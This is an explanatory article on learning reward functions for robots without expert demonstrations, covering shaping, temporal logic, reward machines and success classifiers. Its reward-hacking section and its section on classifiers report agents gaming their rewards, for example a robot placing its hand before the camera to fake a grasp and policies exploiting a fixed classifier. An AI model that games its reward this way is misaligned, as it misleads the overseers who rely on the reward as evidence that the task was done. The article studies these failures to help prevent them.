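# Learning a reward from goals or language when there are no expert demonstrations

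## What a reward is and what can replace demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that rates what it did, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Games come with a score that can serve as the reward, but most real tasks do not, and writing a good reward by hand is difficult. One common solution is to record an expert doing the task and infer the expert's goal from the recording. This doesn't work when nobody can demonstrate the task. Even then, a person can often show a finished result, describe it in words or list what a good result needs, and a range of methods can turn this information into a reward.

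Suppose a robot arm must put a mug on a shelf without breaking the glasses beside it. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug and the glasses, although a real robot usually has only camera images to work from. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, also called a rollout when a policy produced it. The *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s.

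Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, state the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T₋₁ ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, T is the number of steps, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, which can vary because both the policy and the world may involve chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 at the step when the mug comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.99. Success at step 100 gives a return of about 0.37, and success at step 200 about 0.13, so a fast policy ranks above a slow one. The *intended task*, which is what the user wants, includes the glasses, but this reward does not, and anything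 the reward function leaves out has no influence on which policy ranks highest.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. For the mug, an engineer might steer the arm by remote control through twenty good attempts. Each is a *demonstration*, a trajectory in which an expert performs the task. The engineer assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ might record the mug's distance from the shelf and any contact with a glass. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights w, finds a policy that does well under them, compares it with the demonstrations and adjusts the weights so that the demonstrations score higher. It repeats these steps until the policy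 matches the demonstrations.

A learned reward can carry over to new situations better than copied actions can, though copying the expert directly would be simpler. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns to drive across a city. Having copied the expert's right turn at one junction is useless at a junction the expert never visited, but a preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there.

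The inference has no unique answer, however. If every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so the demonstrations are trivially optimal. One early fix was to look for weights under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin. This works better on clean data than on real recordings. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, real recordings are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the chosen features miss things the expert cared about. Another fix, maximum entropy, picks the least committal explanation that fits the data. The agent can also perform nearly as well as the expert even if the true weights remain unknown. If its policy's discounted feature totals are within ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's under any weight vector of length at most 1. But this guarantee depends on the expert's totals, which are unavailable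 without an expert.

### What a user can supply instead

Demonstrations can be unavailable for several reasons. The task may be one that nobody can demonstrate, such as steering a robot arm quickly enough to catch a falling glass. The robot's body may also differ from ours, so that a human movement has no counterpart in its joints. Stanford CS 224R's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, lists this among the limits of imitation. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that most inverse reinforcement learning needs new demonstrations whenever the task changes, and a household robot would face thousands of tasks. Finally, many users know only the result they want. They can photograph a tidy shelf, but few could explain how an arm with seven joints should tidy it.

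What the user supplies in place of demonstrations is the *specification*. The table gives the main kinds, each applied to the mug.

| Specification | What the user supplies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Success examples | Fifty photographs of a mug on the shelf beside intact glasses, with no record of how it got there | Which shared feature makes them successes: the mug's position, or the lighting |
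| A goal state | One photograph or set of coordinates to reach | Which details matter, and whether five centimetres to the left would also do |
| A logical formula | "Eventually the mug is on the shelf, and at no time is a glass broken" | How to tell from camera images whether "on the shelf" is true |
| A sentence | "Put the mug on the shelf without breaking the glasses" | Which mug, where on the shelf, and whether nudging a glass is acceptable |
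| A rubric | Weighted criteria, such as 5 points for an upright mug, 5 for unbroken glasses and 1 for glasses left in place | Whether the model that applies the criteria reads them correctly, and what nobody thought to list |

None of these is better than the others in every way. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the reward models it covers take their goal in words, because words are easy to supply and fit existing models, though they can leave physical detail unstated. An image specifies that detail but is sensitive to viewpoint and to the layout of the scene. Formulas and programs are precise when a simulator provides the position of every object, but a real kitchen doesn't provide those positions.

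The choice also determines what kind of learning is possible. For spoken or written instructions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) explains that standard inverse reinforcement learning applies when there are full demonstrations. Without them, a system can learn from pairs of an instruction and a state that satisfies it.

Here, "no demonstrations" means none for the task at hand. Methods often still rely heavily on recordings of other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a learned function that scores states or trajectories and serves as the reward, on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including both expert recordings and failures. A user can then apply it to a new task by typing a sentence. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built theirs largely from successful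 demonstrations and created the missing failures, for instance by pairing a video with an instruction it does not match. Even success examples can come from demonstrations. In one robot experiment presented in Stanford CS 224R, they were the final states of 50 demonstrations.

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the literal meaning of "demonstration-free". Their reward model learns only from a policy's own rollouts, each marked as a success or a failure. But the policies they improved on real robots had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which in robotics usually means imitating recorded demonstrations. To tell whether a method avoids demonstrations, we therefore have to check both how it learns the reward and how its starting policy was trained.

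### Sparse and dense reward

A reward that is 1 when the mug is on the shelf and 0 otherwise is *sparse*. An untrained robot arm almost never succeeds, so nearly all its attempts score 0, and there is no way to tell from the scores which attempt came closest. A *dense* reward gives feedback along the way, for example at every step that brings the mug nearer to the shelf. A *progress reward* scores how far along the task is, either at each step or once at the end of an attempt.

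Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which relates images and text, to score whole attempts at three simulated manipulation tasks. They compared three kinds of score: success or failure, a continuous measure of progress, and progress in five grades. Policies trained on either progress score learned almost as fast as policies that received the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on the learned success-or-failure score did markedly worse. All the policies had been pretrained on demonstrations of the tasks, so the result applies to refining a policy that already partly works and does not show that a progress score could train one from scratch.

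*Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards so that an agent can learn before its first success, but it can change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), uses the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If it also gets 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. The slides also quote a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards the goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

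Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the mug, Φ could be minus the distance to the shelf. Moving closer then earns a bonus, and moving away brings an equal penalty. If the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, the bicycle gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 4 for a step back, so a round trip loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

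The general argument is short. Along a trajectory the added terms sum to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …

and everything between the first term and the last cancels. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That quantity depends on where the attempt began and on nothing the policy did, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Klassen gives the version for single decisions: the value of each action in state s falls by Φ(s), the same for all of them, so their order does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the task, no other form of bonus comes with this guarantee.

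The theorem doesn't guarantee that shaping speeds up learning. The ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, but the agent is still trying to learn that, so engineers use rough estimates such as distance. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping also depends on the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, and that shifting the whole potential up or down can improve learning. Shaping also doesn't fix a bad reward, so if the original reward doesn't account for the glasses, the shaped one won't either.

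Many learned dense rewards fall outside the theorem. Wu and colleagues estimate the probability p that an attempt will succeed and give a reward of p − 1 at each step. They avoid using p itself because a positive reward at each step could favour longer attempts. This correction is sensible, but p − 1 is not a difference of potentials, so it can in principle change which policy is best.

### Reward hacking, false positives and KL divergence

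*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. Suppose one policy sweeps the arm across the shelf, breaks a glass at step 90 and sets the mug down at step 100, while another goes round the glasses and sets the mug down at step 200. The reward from the start of this section gives the first policy 0.37 and the second 0.13. If the reward also subtracted 1 at the moment a glass breaks, as the user would want, the first policy would get about −0.04 and the second would still get 0.13. Training on the original reward therefore favours the policy that breaks the glass.

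*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, that is, if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In the paper's example, a user values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is safe, since no choice of rooms reverses the user's ranking. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the user prefers the other two. The paper proves that if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward gives every policy the same value.

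By that standard practically every reward is hackable, which limits how useful the label is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that we can't tell from the existence of a bad pair whether training will end in a good policy or a harmful one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the stand-in reward does worse on the true reward than a base policy did. In its traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the main road speeds up, but the cars on the ramps stand still, and the result is worse than ordinary human driving. This test is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy, though it requires some measure of the true reward.

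A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the reward model scores as a success. Skalse and colleagues cite the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the reward model scored this as a success. The mug robot could do the same by holding the mug in front of the shelf. An occasional false positive does little harm in a fixed set of recordings, but in reinforcement learning the policy repeats whatever scored well, so a rare error can become frequent. Reward hacking can also happen without a false positive. In a boat-racing game, an agent drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course, and the game counted every point correctly.

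Often the true reward rises at first and collapses only later, while the stand-in keeps climbing. That is one reason to limit how far training moves a policy from its starting point, and the usual measure of the distance is the *KL divergence*. For a single state it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

where π₀ is the initial policy and the sum runs over the possible actions. If the arm at first reaches from the left or the right with equal probability, and after training reaches from the left 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. An unchanged policy scores 0. A policy that takes an action the initial one never took scores infinity. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the return, so that a departure from the initial policy has to earn its cost in reward. How much protection that buys depends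 on the initial policy: if it already knocked over a glass in one attempt out of five, staying close to it will not save the glasses.

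## Stating when a task counts as done, including with logical formulas

The instruction "Put the mug on the shelf without breaking the glasses" does not specify when the mug must be on the shelf. It could be at some moment, at the end of the attempt, or permanently from some moment on. If the reward is 1 at the step when the mug comes to rest, being on the shelf at some moment is enough, so an arm that sets the mug down and knocks it off a second later has done the task. Most users would want the mug to stay on the shelf and no glass to break at any step, even after the mug is in place. Order can also matter, since a robot should rinse a dirty mug before shelving it. Methods that learn from success examples involve a similar choice between an event happening at least at one step, at all steps, or at one given step (the ANY, ALL and AT queries).

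### Tasks that depend on the past

A reward of the form R(s, a) is *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the current state and action. Some tasks don't fit this form. Suppose a robot on a grid must visit square A, then square B, and its state is just the square it stands on. When it arrives at B, its state is the same whether or not it has been to A, so a Markov reward for arriving at B is the same in both cases. A policy based only on this state also can't reliably choose the right direction on a square between A and B, because that direction depends on whether the robot has already visited A.

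Whether a task has this problem therefore depends on what the state contains. A camera can see the shards of a broken glass, but a mug that the robot rinsed and dried may look just like one it never rinsed.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this limit for three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where four policies are acceptable, one per direction.

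The reason is that a Markov reward determines optimality state by state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from those sets. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal actions on every square. A policy that goes north on some squares and east on others must then be optimal too, even though it breaks the rule.

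Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that decide whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task in a finite environment, and return one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm lists every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and each of the listed policies a lower one. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. They also drew random sets of policies in environments with few states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, so these failures also occur outside contrived cases.

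The algorithm is of limited use to someone who cannot demonstrate the task, because they would have to list the acceptable policies. It also needs the environment's transition probabilities (the chance that each action in each state leads to each next state). A more practical approach is to let the user describe the required history and to give the agent a memory of it.

### Linear temporal logic

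*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Computer scientists first used it to specify how programs should behave. A formula starts from *propositions*, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as *shelf* for "the mug is on the shelf". It joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and adds operators for time:

- G φ: φ is true at every step from now on ("always").
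- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true, which must happen.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three standard control problems this way. Balancing a pole is G *up*, driving a car to a goal is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G *up*. The original mug task is

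F *shelf* ∧ G ¬*broken*,

and if the mug has to stay on the shelf, F G *shelf* replaces F *shelf*. With *rinse* true while the mug is under the running tap, the dirty-mug version is

F(*rinse* ∧ F *shelf*) ∧ G ¬*broken*.

Writing a task as a formula means resolving ambiguities in the English. "Visit A, then B" could either allow or forbid a visit to B before A. It usually becomes F(*a* ∧ F *b*), which allows one, so a robot that goes to B, then A, then B again satisfies the formula. If an early visit to B is forbidden, the formula should be (¬*b* U *a*) ∧ F *b*.

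### From a formula to a memory

A computer can track a formula with an *automaton*, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as propositions become true. In the automaton for the dirty mug, each state represents the part of the formula that still has to come true. At the start, that is the whole formula. Once the robot has rinsed the mug, only F *shelf* ∧ G ¬*broken* remains, and once the mug is on the shelf, only G ¬*broken* remains. If a glass breaks, the automaton moves to a state from which nothing that happens later can make the formula true.

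| Automaton state | What still has to come true | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | F(*rinse* ∧ F *shelf*) ∧ G ¬*broken* | to q₁ on *rinse*, to q₃ on *broken* |
| q₁ | F *shelf* ∧ G ¬*broken* | to q₂ on *shelf*, to q₃ on *broken* |
| q₂ | G ¬*broken* | to q₃ on *broken* |
| q₃ | Nothing can help | none |

Putting the dirty mug on the shelf correctly leaves the automaton in q₀. An attempt satisfies the formula if it reaches q₂ and never leaves. Nobody can confirm in finite time that it never leaves, so in practice the attempt has a time limit and counts as a success if it ends in q₂. Formulas in general need a slightly more expressive automaton, the Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless sequence if the sequence takes it through certain states infinitely often. Standard software builds these automata automatically.

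The automaton's state then serves as the agent's memory. After every step, a program checks which propositions are true, updates the automaton and passes its state to the policy along with the camera image. A dry mug in the gripper may look the same in q₀ and q₁, but the policy can now head for the tap in q₀ and for the shelf in q₁. The reward can also depend on the environment's state and the automaton's state together, for example by being 1 when the automaton moves from q₁ to q₂, and it is Markov again with respect to the combined state. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual method, in which one translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, attaches rewards to its moves and runs an ordinary learning algorithm.

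### Reward machines

A user can also skip the formula and directly write an automaton that gives rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *reward machine* as a finite set of states U, a starting state, a set of final states, a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the propositions that are currently true, and a rule that gives the reward. In its running example, which is similar to the mug example, a robot in an office must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on fragile decorations. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the robot gets the coffee, and it ends with a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine ends with no reward.

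A plain formula is either true or false of a trajectory, while a reward machine can give different rewards for different outcomes, such as half a point for shelving a mug without rinsing it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares such languages by the rankings of policies they can produce. LTL and Markov rewards can each produce rankings that the other can't. Reward machines can produce every ranking that Markov rewards can, since a machine with one state is just an ordinary reward function, and they can also produce some that Markov rewards can't. But a reward machine has a finite set of states and can't count without bound, so its rewards can't depend on exactly how many times the robot has visited a square.

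A learning algorithm that has access to the machine can also use it to learn faster. Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the office is a bad place to find coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm also computes what the same step would have earned in every other machine state, so the robot learns how to reach the office before it needs to. They proved that the basic version, which stores a separate value for every state and action, still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states. It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse route, because the policy for getting coffee heads for the nearest coffee machine even when a farther one is closer to the office. They also compute a potential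 for each machine state, so that the shaping bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell rewards progress through the stages of the task.

### SPECTRL

Some specification languages produce graded rewards from the start. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) introduced one of them, SPECTRL. Its main constructs, as *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) sets them out, are "achieve b", which means reaching a state where b is true; "φ ensuring b", which means carrying out φ while b stays true; and a semicolon for "then". The dirty-mug task becomes

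(achieve *rinse* ; achieve *shelf*) ensuring ¬*broken*.

The SPECTRL tool compiles this into a *task monitor*, an automaton that records which parts of the task are complete, and feeds the monitor's state to the policy. It also shapes the reward to make it less sparse, so an attempt that rinsed the mug and then dropped it can score higher than one that never reached the tap. But the score applies to a whole trajectory, and *DistSPECTRL* (2022) points out that it isn't obvious how to use such a score with common algorithms that learn from a reward at each step.

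### Why experience cannot guarantee a good policy

The usual guarantee in learning theory is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one, and the number of steps it needs must have a bound that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula allows this guarantee only if we can always tell whether the formula is true within a fixed number of steps. This rules out both F *shelf* and G ¬*broken*.

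Their argument needs only two environments. Suppose the shelf is inside a cupboard with two buttons. One opens the door and the other locks it for good, but each press works only with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing. In the second environment the buttons are swapped. The best policy keeps pressing the right button and opens the door eventually with certainty, while the wrong button leads with certainty to a locked door. Until some press has an effect, however, the agent can't tell the buttons apart. The chance of seeing any effect in N presses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the proof gives the bound

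N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 161 presses if p is 0.01 and about 16,000 if p is 0.0001. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't fix a number of presses in advance that is enough for every p. An algorithm may well find the right button eventually, but nobody can say beforehand when to trust its answer. Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL algorithms on this problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

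Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications such as "never break a glass". Part of the reason is that a tiny error in a model of the world can change whether a behavior counts as safe. An arm waiting beside the glasses can wait forever if it has no chance of touching them, but if the chance is one in a million per step, it will almost surely break one eventually.

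A discounted reward for reaching the goal changes the task. With γ = 0.99, a careful policy that always succeeds at step 200 earns about 0.13, while a hasty policy that succeeds half the time, at step 100, earns about 0.18. The discounted reward therefore favours the hasty policy, whereas the formula F *shelf* favours the careful one. Raising γ to 0.999 puts the careful policy ahead, 0.82 to 0.45, but if both policies took ten times as long, the hasty one would lead again. Alur and colleagues proved that this can't be fixed in general. In some environments, every discounted reward for "eventually reach the goal" favours the wrong policy under some transition probabilities. Some schemes preserve the best policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

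A time limit restores the guarantee, because events too rare to observe are then also too rare to matter much. If the robot has 100 steps and p is 0.0001, even the right button opens the cupboard only about 1% of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most one percentage point. Discounting has a similar effect, since with γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away counts less than 0.00005 times as much as an immediate one. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) covers both cases with one condition, roughly that a long enough beginning of a trajectory determines its score to any desired precision. Knowing a lower limit on the transition probabilities also helps, because it rules out an arbitrarily small p.

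For most robot tasks, the time limit is the better restriction. Attempts end anyway, and users can understand and check a limit such as "within two minutes", whereas few would notice how a discount factor trades speed against reliability. The negative results matter more for systems meant to run indefinitely, where a requirement that something never happen has no natural end point.

### Translating sentences into formulas

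Few users can write LTL, so researchers have tried using language models to translate ordinary sentences into it. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a test of 5,900 sentences, each paired with an LTL formula. They counted any translation logically equivalent to the reference formula as correct. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right and GPT-5.5 got 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% right when the sentences were instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions.

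These figures probably overstate the error rate on everyday requests. The formulas were randomly generated and could nest temporal operators nine deep, which people don't do in ordinary requests. Some of the English was also faulty. People reviewed the sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. Both models also now have stronger successors.

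Most of the remaining errors are hard to spot because the output is a valid formula with the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for this translation, produces well-formed output 93.7% of the time but captures the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. On the same test, older general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 16%. *LTLGuard* (2026) improved small models by giving them help with the syntax and relevant examples, which raised the share of correct translations from 7.1% to 40.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 31.4% to 67.1% for one with 12 billion.

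*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in failed translations, some of which had more than one. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. Another 29 cases had badly formed propositions, 23 had formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated, and 18 lacked a temporal operator. Omissions are especially dangerous when the formula is used as a reward. If the translation omits "without breaking the glasses", the remaining formula, F *shelf*, is still valid, and a robot can satisfy it while breaking the glasses.

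A program can catch syntax errors in a formula translated from English, but there is usually nothing to check the formula's meaning against. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that in a new domain the only formal statement of the requirement is the one under test. Bayat and colleagues therefore use fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it before they build a controller. This is sensible, but English such as "eventually a holds and eventually b holds" is easy to misread, and they have not yet measured how translation errors and user checks affect the final controllers.

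Translation into reward machines looks more reliable so far, though the tasks were simpler. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) had a language model write a machine ten times for each of twelve tasks, such as collecting three boxes in a given order. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine behaved exactly like an expert's. The other six machines were malformed, so a program could have rejected them. When the model received ready-made propositions, all 120 machines were correct.

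### Detectors for the propositions

All of these methods assume a way to tell, at every step, whether each proposition is true, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the *labelling function*. Outside a simulator, someone has to supply a detector that works from camera images. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found the same gap in existing translators from language to logic. They relied on someone to mark beforehand which phrases were propositions, and they lacked accurate ways to connect those phrases to the world. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses general-purpose models to write both the reward machine and its detectors, but it builds the detectors from the environment's source code. This is close to having a model write the reward code, and it isn't possible without the environment's source code.

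Detector errors matter more here than in an ordinary classifier, because an error can change the automaton's state and that change carries over to later frames. Suppose a detector for *shelf* wrongly fires on 1% of frames, independently each time. Over 200 frames, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%, and one is enough to move the automaton to "done".

Parac and Ardon tested a vision-language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, as the detector. It labelled 99.6% of propositions correctly on a simple grid world and 85.7% in simulated robot scenes. In the robot scenes, accuracy was 99.3% for "the cube is inside the drawer", 74.6% for "the drawer is open" and 59.0% for "the window is fully open". The window was fully open in 36.1% of frames, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right more often, in 63.9% of frames.

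To limit the damage, they keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. They also use physical constraints, so that a false report of an open drawer has little effect while the drawer is still locked. On the task of opening both the drawer and the window, this raised success from 0.59 to 0.98, matching the result with perfect labels. On the task of closing and locking both, success reached only 0.53, against 0.97 with perfect labels. The method also needs each detector's error rates, and estimating them requires some correctly labeled trajectories.

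Even so, splitting the task up worked much better than asking the same model whether the whole task was complete. For putting the cube in the drawer, policies trained on that single question succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 87% for those trained with the reward machine. Experts wrote the reward machines, so the experiment does not test the full path from sentence to behaviour. The training data also involved expert help. On the grid, it came from a scripted policy that headed straight for the next required object 70% of the time. A separate grid experiment gives better evidence for learning without demonstrations. In it, policies trained from scratch by trial and error did as well with the model's labels as with true ones, though the detector had still learned from images that the scripted policy collected.

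## Learning a reward from examples of success

A formula such as F *shelf* needs a detector for "the mug is on the shelf". If a user can photograph the finished task, an engineer can train a detector on the photographs and use its output as the reward, without any formula. Suppose the user supplies fifty photographs of a mug on the shelf beside intact glasses. The engineer records images while the robot arm moves at random, then trains a neural network to distinguish them from the user's photographs. This network is a *success classifier*, which takes an image s and outputs p(s), an estimate of the probability that the task is done.

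*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses log p(s) as the reward, where p(s) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that state s is a success. The reward is 0 when p(s) is 1 and negative otherwise, for example −0.1 when p(s) is 0.9 and −4.6 when it is 0.01. The logarithm gives the agent more guidance while it is far from success. If p(s) rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward rises by 2.3, but it would rise by only 0.009 if the reward were p(s) itself.

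### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

A classifier's output is reliable only for images that resemble its training data, and a policy in training soon produces images unlike that data. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a blog post about the same work, shows a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm learned to move in a peculiar way that the negative examples did not cover, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker.

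High accuracy on a test set doesn't rule this out, since training can lead the robot to errors too rare to appear in the test set. A user could in principle prevent this by supplying negative examples from every part of the space the robot can reach. For the mug, these would include the gripper covering the camera, the mug held up in front of the shelf, the mug balanced on a glass, and many situations nobody would think of in advance.

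### Treating the reward as the probability of an event

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method, VICE, that retrains the classifier as the policy learns. They also gave the reward a more precise meaning. Let e_t = 1 if a chosen event, such as "the mug is on the shelf beside intact glasses", happens at step t, and set

r(s_t, a_t) = log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t).

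Any reward with an upper limit fits this form once we subtract a constant to make its maximum 0. The user then chooses when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues call the choices queries. For an attempt with event probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, the queries give these scores:

- ALL, the event happens at every step: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.
- AT, the event happens at one given step t*: the probability at that step.
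- ANY, the event happens at least once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

Suppose that in one attempt the arm hovers near the shelf for three steps, with an event probability of 0.4 at each step. In another, it fetches the mug and shelves it at the last step, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. Hovering scores higher under ALL (0.064 against 0.0024). Shelving the mug scores higher under ANY (0.955 against 0.784) and under AT with t* = 3 (0.95 against 0.4).

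Ordinary reinforcement learning sums the rewards from all steps, and the sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. An engineer who uses log p(s) as the reward at every step has therefore chosen ALL, perhaps unintentionally. ALL suits tasks such as balancing or avoiding a collision, while ANY is closer to what most people mean by finishing a task.

To choose actions, the agent needs to know how likely the event is from the current step onwards. Call this probability β. Under ALL, the event must happen now and at every later step, so β is p times the expected β of the next state. Under ANY, it can happen now or, failing that, later, so β is p plus (1 − p) times the expected β of the next state. With Q = log β and s′ standing for the next state, the backup equations are

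ALL: Q(s, a) = log p + log E[exp V(s′)]

ANY: Q(s, a) = log( p + (1 − p) · E[exp V(s′)] )

where E averages over possible next states and V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da combines the values of all actions in a state. AT uses the ALL equation but includes the first term only at step t*. For the attempt that ends on the shelf, working backwards under ANY gives 0.95 at the last step, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9525 at the middle step, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9525 ≈ 0.955 at the first.

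Taken literally, these equations are too optimistic when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a throw lands on target one time in ten. All the successful attempts landed on target, so conditioning on success makes the throw look reliable. Fu and colleagues therefore keep the true transition probabilities fixed and let only the policy change.

The first comparison of queries used handwritten event probabilities, which fell with distance from a target. A simulated running robot trained with ANY came within 0.97 of its target on average, compared with 2.01 for ALL, but its average distance over the whole attempt was about the same (1.35 for ANY and 1.33 for ALL). An arm that threw a block showed the same pattern, with closest distances of 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL.

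When ANY uses probabilities from a learned classifier, small errors add up over a long attempt, like the false alarms of the *shelf* detector, so an arm that does nothing for long enough can score close to 1.

### Using the policy's own states as negatives

VICE finds its negative examples by repeating this loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to separate the user's success examples from those recordings.
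3. Update the policy to make the event more probable under the chosen query.

If the policy finds an odd arm position that scores 1.0, images of that position become negative examples in the next round and their score falls, so the user doesn't have to anticipate such positions.

The classifier has a particular form,

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / ( p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s) ),

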